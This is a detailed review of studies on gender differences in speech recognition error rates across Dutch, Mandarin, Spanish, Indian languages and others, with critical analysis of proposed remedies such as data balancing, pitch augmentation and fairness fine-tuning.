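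"Hybrid" is the older design. Six of the 20 gaps are significant, and five of those favour women.

Among native speakers, the gap grows with age, from near zero in most comparisons of young children to two to four points for teenagers and five or more for people over 65. This fits the idea that the gap depends on differences that develop as people grow up, such as in voice or speech habits. But the oldest group had only 23 men, and the 2021 results suggest that region also mattered. Among older readers from the south of the Netherlands, men's error rate was 8 points higher than women's, while among those from the region between west and north, men's was slightly lower.

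Feng and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end recogniser is more prone to gender bias. The significance labels exaggerate the contrast, since gaps of 5.1 and 5.3 points for older readers fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The gaps still give the conclusion some support, because the end-to-end model was more favourable to women in nine of the ten comparisons, by 1.3 points on average.

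Because the same people read and talked, the recordings also show how the speaking situation affects the gap. With the end-to-end model, the gap moved in women's favour in all five groups when they talked to a machine instead of reading, by 1.7 points on average. With the hybrid model, it moved in men's favour in three groups, in women's favour in one and stayed the same in one, and the average hardly changed. This only partly supports the idea that men do worse when they choose their own words. Dutch men also did worse than women when reading, whereas in the English tests with fixed text, systems mostly made more errors on women.

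Men's error rates were higher on nearly all sounds, so the extra errors did not come from a few difficult ones. Four of the five sounds that the recognisers got wrong most often were the same for women and men. The training data contained 230 hours of male speech and 193 of female speech, so a shortage of male speech does not explain the extra errors either.

Feng and colleagues found no significant gender gap in Mandarin. They tested 37 women and 41 men who read aloud, and men's character error rate was 0.4 points higher with both recognisers. Feng and colleagues infer that gender bias depends on the language, but their Mandarin and Dutch tests differ in too many ways to support this. Only the Mandarin recordings came from the same corpus as the training data. The Mandarin test also counted characters, and its overall error rate was only about 3 per cent, so a gap of 0.4 points is more than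 a tenth of the total.

### Whisper on Dutch sentences and broadcasts

Raes and colleagues tested five sizes of Whisper on Dutch sentences from Common Voice, read by 133 women and 502 men. The smallest model did slightly worse on women, while the other four did slightly worse on men. The gap was significant for the two largest models. The largest had an error rate of 6.7 per cent for women and 7.4 per cent for men.

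One study concludes that larger models are more biased, but the gap in percentage points shrank as the models grew, from 1.6 against women for the smallest model to 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 against men for the others. The relative gap grew because everybody's error rate fell. A small gap is also easier to detect with a better recogniser, since speakers' error rates usually vary less when most are low.

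They then used almost 37 hours of Dutch public broadcasting, from 62 television shows and four radio shows, and worked out the speakers' gender from clues such as their names. The table shows error rates in per cent for the two largest models.

| Programmes | Medium: men | Medium: women | Large: men | Large: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and politics | 19.9 | 15.7 | 51.0 | 42.1 |
| Comedy, children's and informal talk shows | 31.2 | 36.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 |
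| Radio | 33.1 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 71.7 |
| All | 28.2 | 22.3 | 71.4 | 62.6 |

All five models did better on women in news, politics and radio. They did better on men in informal television shows, but that gap was never significant. This pattern is hard to explain if men's casual speech causes their errors, because men should then do worst in the informal shows. Those shows include children's programmes and comedy, which may contain exaggerated voices, and Raes and colleagues do not separate them from talk shows.

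They propose that a recogniser is fair if the higher of the error rates for men and women is at most 1.25 times the lower, a limit they chose after talking to the broadcaster. The large model is the only one that passes for every type of programme, and they call it the fairest. Its overall ratio is 1.14, against 1.26 for the medium model, but the ratio is low because the model makes many errors for both men and women. It gets seven in ten of men's words wrong, and its absolute gap is 8.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the medium model.

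Raes and colleagues suspect that the large model is too complex for the task. A fault in the setup seems more likely, because the same model had the lowest error rate on Common Voice. Its broadcast results are therefore poor evidence about gender bias.

### YouTube's Spanish captions

In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) took Spanish sentences from 278 speakers in seven countries and joined them into half-hour files with pauses in between. They then uploaded the files to YouTube and downloaded the captions.

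Women and men had almost the same error rate, 14.5 and 14.6 per cent respectively, when capitalisation was ignored. Within countries, the gap was up to about two points, with higher error rates for women among Venezuelans and Argentines and for men among Chileans and Peruvians. But each group had only 11 to 30 people, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

The overall result is stronger than most findings of no gap, because Jimenez and Kern fitted a regression with a term for each speaker. After allowing for country, men's error rate was 0.4 points below women's, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 points below to 1.4 above. This interval excludes a gap close to the 13 points that Tatman reported for English in 2016. The difference between the two studies doesn't show that YouTube fixed a problem, since the language, the speech and the software all differ.

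Loudness mattered much more. A recording's average amplitude was about 0.026 for women and 0.027 for men, and an increase of 0.01 went with about 7 fewer errors per hundred words. Pitch also seemed to matter, with fewer errors on higher voices, but the effect disappeared once the regression included loudness.

The dialect results need more care than the gender results. Puerto Rican speakers had the fewest errors, but all five of them were women. The Mexican recordings came from TEDx talks, while those from the other countries came from a corpus in which volunteers mostly read scripted sentences.

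### Psychiatric interviews in India

In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) transcribed 162 psychiatric interviews in Hindi, Kannada and Indian English, which clinicians had recorded on phones in busy wards. Of the eight recognisers they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro made by far the fewest errors, but they used Saarika-2.5, from the Indian company Sarvam, for the gender comparison. It was the best of the recognisers that timestamped each word.

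Women had the higher error rate in Hindi (56.2 per cent, against 46.5 for men), but men had the higher rate in English (47.3 against 44.4) and Kannada (59.8 against 49.9). Kumar and colleagues add that every recogniser based on Whisper also did worse on women than on men in Hindi, by 2 to 10 points.

The paper's breakdown by role conflicts with its overall Hindi result. Among Hindi-speaking patients, the error rate was 55.0 per cent for women and 62.4 for men. Among doctors, it was 45.2 for women and 56.7 for men. The figure for all men, whether an average or a median, must lie between those for male patients and male doctors, but it is 46.5, lower than both. The figure for all women is higher than those for female patients and female doctors. The two sets of numbers can't come from the same calculation, so the table doesn't support a firm conclusion about Hindi.

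A few doctors may also explain much of the gender gap for the three languages combined. Only seven of the 117 speakers were doctors or therapists. Male and female patients had almost equal error rates, 63.2 and 62.6 per cent, while male doctors had a rate of 65.6 per cent and female doctors 48.4 per cent. (The paper's text, however, gives male patients the highest rate.) A handful of women who spoke clearly, perhaps closer to the phone, could produce the difference between the doctors.

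Kumar and colleagues suggest that men fare worse because male voices are close to the frequency of noise, which they put at 300 hertz, while female voices are higher. The pitch measurements from Jimenez and Kern contradict this. Men in their Spanish recordings had an average pitch of 126 hertz and women 193, so women's voices were closer to 300 hertz. A voice also has energy at every multiple of its pitch, including 252 and 378 hertz for the men's average and 386 for the women's, so noise around 300 hertz would overlap with both.

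If the explanation is correct, men should also do worse in every language recorded on the same wards, but Kumar and colleagues' Hindi result conflicts with this. Noise could still affect the genders differently. They could test this by measuring the noise in each speaker's recordings and checking whether the gender gap shrinks among speakers with equally clear audio.

### Recognisers that write sounds

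Recognisers that output phonetic symbols show little sign of a consistent gender gap. Saha and colleagues found only one significant gap, against women, when they tested the model ZIPA on WAXAL, the only one of their four corpora that contains African languages and not English.

The other model, WhisperIPA, had an error rate on WAXAL that was 14.9 points higher for men. This gap is more than twice as large as ZIPA's but was not significant, which Saha and colleagues attribute to the small male sample of 52. Because the two models' gaps were in opposite directions on the same corpus, the cause is more likely to lie in the models than in women's or men's speech. Even if there were no real gaps, eight independent comparisons would have about an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one result significant at the 1 per cent level.

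### The direction of the gap by language and kind of speech

The table sets out the results by language. "Neither" means that the researchers found no reliable difference.

| Language | Kind of speech | Recogniser | Who had more errors | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 languages | Read sentences, Common Voice | Whisper, SeamlessM4T | Depends on language; women slightly, on average | Attanasio and colleagues |
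| 19 languages | Read sentences, Fleurs | Whisper, SeamlessM4T | Depends on language; men slightly, on average | Attanasio and colleagues |
| 11 languages | Parliamentary speeches | Whisper, SeamlessM4T | Depends on language; almost equal on average | Attanasio and colleagues |
| Dutch | Reading and talking to a machine, teenagers and over-65s | Hybrid and end-to-end | Men | Feng and colleagues |
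| Dutch | Reading and talking to a machine, children of 7–11 | Hybrid and end-to-end | Mostly neither | Feng and colleagues |
| Dutch | Read sentences | Whisper, two largest sizes | Men | Raes and colleagues |
| Dutch | News, politics and radio | Whisper, five sizes | Men, not always significantly | Raes and colleagues |
| Dutch | Informal television | Whisper, five sizes | Women, not significantly | Raes and colleagues |
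| Mandarin | Read sentences | Hybrid and end-to-end | Neither | Feng and colleagues |
| Spanish | Scripted sentences and talks | YouTube captions | Neither | Jimenez and Kern |
| Hindi | Psychiatric interviews | Sarvam | Unclear | Kumar and colleagues |
| Indian English, Kannada | Psychiatric interviews | Sarvam | Men, from few doctors | Kumar and colleagues |
| African languages | WAXAL corpus | ZIPA, WhisperIPA | Women with ZIPA, men with WhisperIPA (not significant) | Saha and colleagues |

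Dutch is the only language here for which results mostly agree across several recognisers and separate groups of speakers, with men recognised worse by roughly one to six points. If a new Dutch test found a large gap against women, its speakers and recordings would therefore need a closer look. For most of the other languages, there are one or two earlier results to compare with, often from a few dozen people.

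Studies have not yet shown whether language itself changes the gap, because those that compared languages also changed the speakers, the recordings or the amount of training data. Fleurs comes closest to a fair comparison, since its readers work from the same sentences in every language. But Attanasio and colleagues estimate that most of its languages have fewer than 20 readers of each gender, which is usually too few to detect a gap of two points.

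## Finding the cause of a gap and reducing it

A tester who has found a systematic gender gap and ruled out other differences between the speakers still doesn't know why the recogniser produces it. Researchers have attributed such gaps to a shortage of women's voices in training data, the pitch of those voices, background noise and the way models represent speech internally. Where recognisers do worse on men's conversational speech, researchers have pointed to men's looser pronunciation and more frequent disfluencies. The best way to test an explanation is to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and measure accuracy for both genders again. If the gap narrows, the change may also work as a remedy.

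### Women's share of the training data

In the French broadcasts that Garnerin and colleagues used for training in 2019, women made up 33.16 per cent of the 2,506 speakers and 22.57 per cent of the speaking time. The recogniser averaged a WER of 42.9 per cent for women and 34.3 per cent for men. Nearly all of the gap came from people who spoke little in a programme, among whom women averaged 49.0 per cent and men 38.6. Among the "anchors", who spoke often and at length, the median WER was 21 per cent for both genders. In prepared speech, women's median WER was slightly lower than men's, but in spontaneous speech women averaged 61.3 per cent and men 46.5.

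Garnerin and colleagues' explanation is that the recogniser adapts to each speaker using that person's own recordings. Anchors supply plenty of audio for this, but occasional speakers supply little, so for them the recogniser depends on what it learned in training, mostly from men. The explanation is plausible, but they did not change the training data or switch off the adaptation to see whether a gap then appeared among anchors. The spontaneous speech also came from only seven shows, about 14 of the 70 test hours, and the women and men on those shows may have differed in other ways.

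In a 2021 experiment, Garnerin and colleagues trained end-to-end recognisers from scratch on LibriSpeech audiobooks and varied the proportion read by women. Each training set had 3,816 books, except for two single-gender sets, one read only by men and one only by women, which had 2,671 each. Three of the larger sets had an even split between women and men but different readers. All the models transcribed the same 87 books from LibriSpeech's "clean" test set, read by 40 people.

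| Women's share of training books | Women's WER | Men's WER | Women's minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| 50%, set A | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| 50%, set B | 10.2% | 8.1% | 2.1 |
| 50%, set C | 8.3% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 |

Garnerin and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute a strong influence to the gender mix, partly because the gap passed their 1 per cent threshold with some training sets and not with others. The size of the gaps, in the last column, is more informative than whether each one passed the threshold. The gap shrinks whenever women's share of the training data rises, though it varies among the three evenly split sets. The effect is large at the extremes and modest in between, where going from 30 to 70 per cent women cut the gap by 1.3 points.

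The mix of men and women in the training data doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, the men-only model's gap against women would be about as large as the women-only model's gap against men. The men-only model's gap was 5.6 points and the women-only model's was 1.8. Because the two gaps run in opposite directions, they average to 1.9 points against women, about the same as the gap with an even split. Either women's voices are harder for this kind of recogniser, or the women in this test set happen to be harder to transcribe than the men. The second is a serious possibility because two other recognisers also made more errors on women than on men in this set, but fewer on women than on men in LibriSpeech's "other" set.

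### Gender and individual readers

Sets B and C contained equal numbers of books by women and men, but the model trained on B had an overall WER of 9.31 per cent and the model trained on C had 7.65 per cent. That difference of 1.7 points is about as large as the gap between the genders. Garnerin and colleagues infer that gender matters little compared with individual variation, and question whether it is a useful category for studying speech recognition.

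The results support a narrower conclusion. Replacing the readers of set B with those of set C lowered the error rate by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men, so the gap changed by about half a point. The choice of individual readers mostly affected overall accuracy, while the gender mix affected how errors were divided between women and men. A developer who only counts the women in a training set will therefore learn something about the gap but very little about overall accuracy. The amount of data matters even more for accuracy. The same design trained on all 5,466 books had a WER of 4.2 per cent.

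A test set of 40 readers, 20 of each gender, can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. If readers' error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, that is 4.4 points, and only the men-only model has a gap that large. Counting the 87 books separately, as Garnerin and colleagues did, doesn't change that. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model transcribed the same readers and the differences between voices largely cancel out. The researchers did not use this advantage when they compared the 30, 50 and 70 per cent models, because they used a test meant for independent samples. They found no significant difference. Such a small test set is better suited to showing that a change in training altered the gap than to showing that women in general have higher error rates.

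### Fine-tuning Whisper on eleven mixes

Most developers now fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset. ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech files, raising the share read by women from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. They tested every model on the "other" set.

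| Women's share of files | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's WER | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Men's WER | 8.4 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

An even split of women and men in the training data gave a gap of 0.44 points, compared with 0.09 points when 60 per cent were women. The overall error rate was lowest, at 7.58 per cent, with 70 per cent women. ElGhazaly and colleagues therefore recommend a share of around 60 to 70 per cent women.

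The results look too erratic for that. The overall error rate is 9.1 per cent with 60 per cent women, 7.6 with 70 and 9.9 with 80, and no plausible effect of the gender mix would make it fall and rise so sharply. Garnerin and colleagues' three even splits differed by up to 2.5 points because the readers differed, and ElGhazaly and colleagues report only one model for each mix. The correlation between women's share and men's disadvantage is about 0.36, which chance could easily produce with eleven points.

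Training Whisper further on men's speech alone produced the smallest gap, 0.06 points, whereas Garnerin and colleagues' men-only model did 5.6 points worse on women. Whisper's gap probably stayed small because it had already learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech by women and men, and a few thousand more files did not erase what it had learned from women's speech.

ElGhazaly and colleagues looked for other explanations. The training sets did not differ noticeably in text difficulty or in how closely their content resembled the test set, but they did differ in the speakers' pitch. Sets dominated by men contained few high voices, and sets dominated by women contained few low ones. The researchers suggest that a wider range of pitches lowers the error rate. They judged this by comparing plots, and one result in their table casts doubt on it. Women's error rate was the same with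 the men-only set, which had the fewest high voices, as with a set split evenly between men and women.

The size and direction of the gap before fine-tuning are also uncertain. In this study, the small Whisper model initially did 2.6 points worse on women. A later paper, *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025), reports error rates of 7.31 per cent for women and 7.91 for men with the same model and test set, which reverses the gap. The later paper describes normalising the texts and the earlier one doesn't mention it, so differences in number formats and spelling may have produced some of the original gap. Fine-tuning on LibriSpeech trains a model to write in LibriSpeech's format, which would reduce such errors without making the model better at recognising women's speech.

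Researchers have also varied the recordings used in pre-training, the stage before a model sees any transcripts. Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (*A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, 2022) compared French models pre-trained on one gender with models pre-trained on a balanced mix, and found that the relative gap between women and men did not vary strongly. Maison and Estève (*Some voices are too common*, 2023) fine-tuned a French model on various training sets of a fixed size, and they stress the importance of speaker diversity.

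### How the input carries pitch

Many recognisers, including Whisper, receive the energy of each slice of sound in a set of frequency bands, often 80 of them. The bands follow the mel scale, which makes them narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. This input has no separate number for pitch, but pitch affects the pattern of energy across the bands. The multiples of a voice's pitch, called harmonics, show up as separate peaks in the low, narrow bands and blur together in the high, wide ones.

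The wider spacing of harmonics in high voices could make them harder to recognise. Vowels differ in their resonances, which appear as broad regions of strong harmonics. Between 300 and 900 hertz, a voice with a pitch of 120 hertz has five harmonics and one with a pitch of 200 hertz has only three, so the position of a resonance is less clear in the higher voice. Tests on speakers don't consistently support this physical argument. In many of them, systems recognise women's speech more accurately than men's, and shifting the pitch of one woman's recordings made no significant difference to YouTube's captions.

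Some models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn their own features from the raw sound wave, so they have access to all the information about pitch.

### Altering pitch in the training recordings

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, tried to make up for a shortage of women's voices by creating artificial ones. They trained a recogniser on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70 per cent of it spoken by men. During training, software altered some of the recordings. It measured a recording's median pitch, drew a new median at random from a bell curve centred on 250 hertz for a female target or 140 hertz for a male one, and rescaled the whole pitch contour to match. To change a voice to the other gender, it also raised or lowered the resonances by 20 per cent.

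Fucci and colleagues compared two policies for altering the training recordings. "Random" alters half of them and gives each altered one a female or male target with equal probability, which raises the share of female-sounding speech from 30 to 40 per cent. "Opposite" always uses the other gender as the target, and alters 30 per cent of the women's recordings and 70 per cent of the men's. They describe the result as perfectly balanced, but about 70 per cent of the training speech would sound female (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7), which reverses the original imbalance.

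The table gives the WER in per cent on two sets of TED talks. The third row gives results for a standard technique that slightly stretches or compresses all the frequencies, regardless of gender.

| Training recordings | 27 talks: women | 27 talks: men | 12 talks: women | 12 talks: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.51 | 10.79 | 8.72 | 6.59 |
| Random | 7.67 | 10.50 | 8.10 | 6.62 |
| Standard frequency warping | 8.61 | 11.03 | 9.04 | 7.61 |
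| Opposite | 7.70 | 10.59 | 8.40 | 7.02 |

With the random policy, women's error rate fell by 0.84 points on one set and 0.62 on the other. Men's fell by 0.29 points on the first set and rose by 0.03 on the second. The opposite policy raised men's error rate by 0.43 points on the second set, as one would expect if it left male-sounding voices in the minority.

Before any alteration, this recogniser did worse on men in the set of 27 talks and worse on women in the set of 12. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents explain the men's result, since the men in the larger set included many non-native speakers. Because the method helps women most, it narrowed the gap in the smaller set but widened it in the larger one, from 2.3 to 2.8 points. Men's error rate also fell.

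In further runs without the change in resonances, women's relative gain was about 37 per cent smaller on both sets. When the software also kept each voice within the usual pitch range of its own gender, the overall improvement disappeared. The gains were largest at pitches that are rare for either gender, such as the range of 200 to 220 hertz where women's and men's voices overlap. This fits the view that a recogniser does badly on kinds of voices that were rare in its training data, and that a voice can be rare because of its pitch. It gives weaker support to the idea that high pitch is difficult in itself. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because one set had only 12 speakers and the other 27.

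### Noise and speech enhancement

Noise can change a gap even when the recogniser stays the same. *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (Monir, Magron and Serizel, 2025) simulated a listener wearing hearing aids with four microphones, in a room with a speaker in front and a noise source to one side. The speech came from LibriSpeech's "clean" test set. The noise, built from the voices of five men and five women, had the frequency profile of speech but no words. Three enhancement programs, which try to remove noise, processed the recordings, and five recognisers transcribed the results. The figures are averages over all the programs and recognisers.

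| Noise level | Men's WER | Women's WER | Gap | Men's rate ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise three times as powerful as the speech | 70.2% | 61.4% | 8.8 points | 1.14 |
| Equal power | 31.6% | 27.2% | 4.4 points | 1.16 |
| Speech three times as powerful | 17.9% | 16.5% | 1.4 points | 1.08 |

The difference was significant at the two higher noise levels, whereas other recognisers usually do better on the men in this test set when there is no added noise. Monir and colleagues found no significant difference between the genders in how much noise reached the microphones relative to the speech. After enhancement, however, women's speech was significantly freer of noise in most conditions. In their spectra, men's "p" and "t" sounds had more of their energy below 100 hertz, while women's had more above it, where they stood out better from the noise.

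Monir and colleagues give no error rates for unenhanced recordings, so the gap could come from the enhancement programs, the recognisers, or both. A tester can separate these effects by transcribing each noisy recording with and without enhancement, then comparing the change in error rate for women with the change for men. The result also needs checking with other kinds of noise, since traffic or kitchen sounds cover different frequencies.

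### Where self-supervised models become unfair

A self-supervised model learns from recordings without transcripts, for instance by predicting stretches of audio hidden during training. Developers then add a decoder and fine-tune the model to write text. If the first stage creates a gap, a fair second stage may be unable to remove it.

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (April 2026) looked for the stage at which a gap arises. These models process sound in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers froze seven self-supervised models and Whisper's encoder, then trained a decoder made of a single linear layer to transcribe speech from each layer in turn. A decoder this simple can do little to create or correct a bias, so a gap in its errors should come from the layer below. They used voice commands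 from the Sonos and Fair-Speech corpora and repeated each experiment five times.

Error rates differed between groups of speakers from the first layer. Children and non-native speakers had the highest error rates, and their disadvantage grew in the later layers as overall accuracy improved. Fine-tuning on transcribed English speech lowered error rates but barely changed the differences between groups, even with a training method meant to hide who is speaking. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues conclude that the bias is established in pre-training and is hard to remove afterwards.

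That conclusion applies much more to age, native language and dialect than to gender. In the Sonos results, the gender gap in transcription barely changed from layer to layer. Women did fare worse at most layers when the same models were used to identify speakers, but that is a different task. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that self-supervised pre-training produces a gender gap in speech-to-text. Models pre-trained only on French showed the same pattern of errors by group as those pre-trained on English, which suggests that the mix of speakers in pre-training was not the main cause of the differences between groups.

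### Removing or shifting gender information

Simple probes can detect a speaker's gender from a recogniser's internal representations. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, examined what happens when this information is removed from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. After each layer, they made the smallest change that gave women and men the same average representation. A linear probe can then no longer tell the genders apart.

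The early layers restored the information almost completely, because gender was still present in more complex combinations of the numbers. In the last two layers the removal lasted. Wav2vec 2.0's WER on LibriSpeech barely changed, from 2.76 to 2.77 per cent, but HuBERT's rose from 2.07 to 2.90 per cent. That is 40 per cent more errors, a larger effect than the slight one Krishnan and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that a model can mostly work without this information, but because they report only overall error rates, it doesn't show whether removing it helps women or men.

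*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (September 2026) does give results by gender. In English recordings from Common Voice, men had the higher error rate with all three recognisers that the researchers tested, so they pushed the men's recordings towards the women's inside the model. At one layer, they added a fixed vector to the internal representation H of every moment of speech:

H ← H + α · v / ‖v‖

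Here v is the direction that best separates men from women according to a probe, ‖v‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the shift. In Whisper, the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classed as female rose from 5.5 to 99.9 per cent. Men's WER fell from 12.81 to 12.57 per cent, closing about a third of the 0.76-point gap. In wav2vec 2.0, the probe misclassified men's recordings about as often, but men's WER rose from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent.

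Even the small gain in Whisper may be overstated, because the researchers chose their 22 final settings after trying many others and did not check whether a random vector of the same length would have worked as well. The method also requires each speaker's gender before transcription starts, which few services have or should have.

### Fine-tuning for fairness

In the November 2025 study, ElGhazaly and colleagues fine-tuned the small Whisper model on Fair-Speech, where men fare worse. They compared plain fine-tuning with three alternatives. One used equal amounts of speech by women and men. Another added copies of the recordings in which software had replaced each voice with one of the opposite gender. The third, contrastive learning, used the copies differently. It added a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

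L = (1 − α) · L_text + α · L_contrast

L_text measures transcription errors. L_contrast is small when the model represents a sentence and its gender-swapped copy in nearly the same way and represents different sentences differently. The weight α was 0.05 in one version and 0.2 in another.

The researchers tested the models on held-out Fair-Speech recordings and on three corpora not used in fine-tuning, including EdAcc, which contains video calls between friends with many English accents. Every method lowered WER for both genders on Fair-Speech. Plain fine-tuning lowered it most, from 15.23 to 8.39 per cent for men and from 7.06 to 5.22 per cent for women. But on EdAcc, plain fine-tuning raised WER from 29 to 39 per cent for women and from 31 to 41 per cent for men.

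ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that gains in fairness may not carry over to other kinds of speech, and that gains from balanced data carry over better. The first point is well supported. The second is doubtful because they chose a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, for some methods than for others. The rate was a hundred times higher for plain fine-tuning and for contrastive learning with α = 0.05 than for the other methods, and those two models were the ones that failed on new kinds of speech. Women supplied 11,537 of the training recordings and men 9,639, so balancing can have removed only a small part of the data. The lower learning rate is a likelier reason for the better results than the balanced data.

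### Measured effects of the remedies

A gap can narrow because results improve for the worse-served group or because they get worse for the better-served group. The table separates these two cases. Changes are in percentage points of WER, and a minus sign means fewer errors.

| Remedy and test | Worse served at first | Women's change | Men's change | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of books raised from 30% to 70%, audiobooks | Women | −1.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.3 |
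| Pitch altered, random policy, 12 talks | Women | −0.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Pitch altered, opposite policy, 12 talks | Women | −0.3 | +0.4 | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Pitch altered, random policy, 27 talks | Men | −0.8 | −0.3 | 2.3 → 2.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, Fair-Speech | Men | −1.8 | −6.8 | 8.2 → 3.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning, EdAcc | Men | +10.0 | +9.5 | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| Balanced fine-tuning, EdAcc | Men | −2.8 | −2.2 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
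| Contrastive learning (α = 0.05), EdAcc | Men | +7.7 | +6.3 | 2.2 → 0.9 |
| Men's representations shifted, Whisper | Men | not shifted | −0.2 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Men's representations shifted, wav2vec 2.0 | Men | not shifted | +0.1 | 3.5 → 3.7 |

Contrastive learning with the smaller weight would be the best choice for EdAcc if only the gap mattered, but it raised errors by a fifth for men and a quarter for women. Balanced fine-tuning widened the gap on the same recordings but improved the transcripts for both men and women. Of the two pitch policies, the opposite policy narrowed the gap slightly more than the random one, but over half of that narrowing came from extra errors on men.

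Adding women's recordings and randomly altering pitch were the two remedies that improved recognition for women where it had been worse than for men, and neither made it meaningfully worse for men. The evidence for adding women's recordings comes from one recogniser trained from scratch, but the gender mix of a small fine-tuning set seems to matter much less for a large pre-trained model. Fine-tuning brought the largest gains for the worse-served group, provided that the users speak like the people in the training set.

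Many organisations use a finished product they can't retrain, so their choice of recogniser may matter more than any remedy. On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, not adjusted for gender, made fewer errors on both women and men than the best fine-tuned version of the small Whisper model, although its gap was half a point larger. The comparison is rough because ElGhazaly and colleagues scored their fine-tuned model on only a tenth of the corpus.
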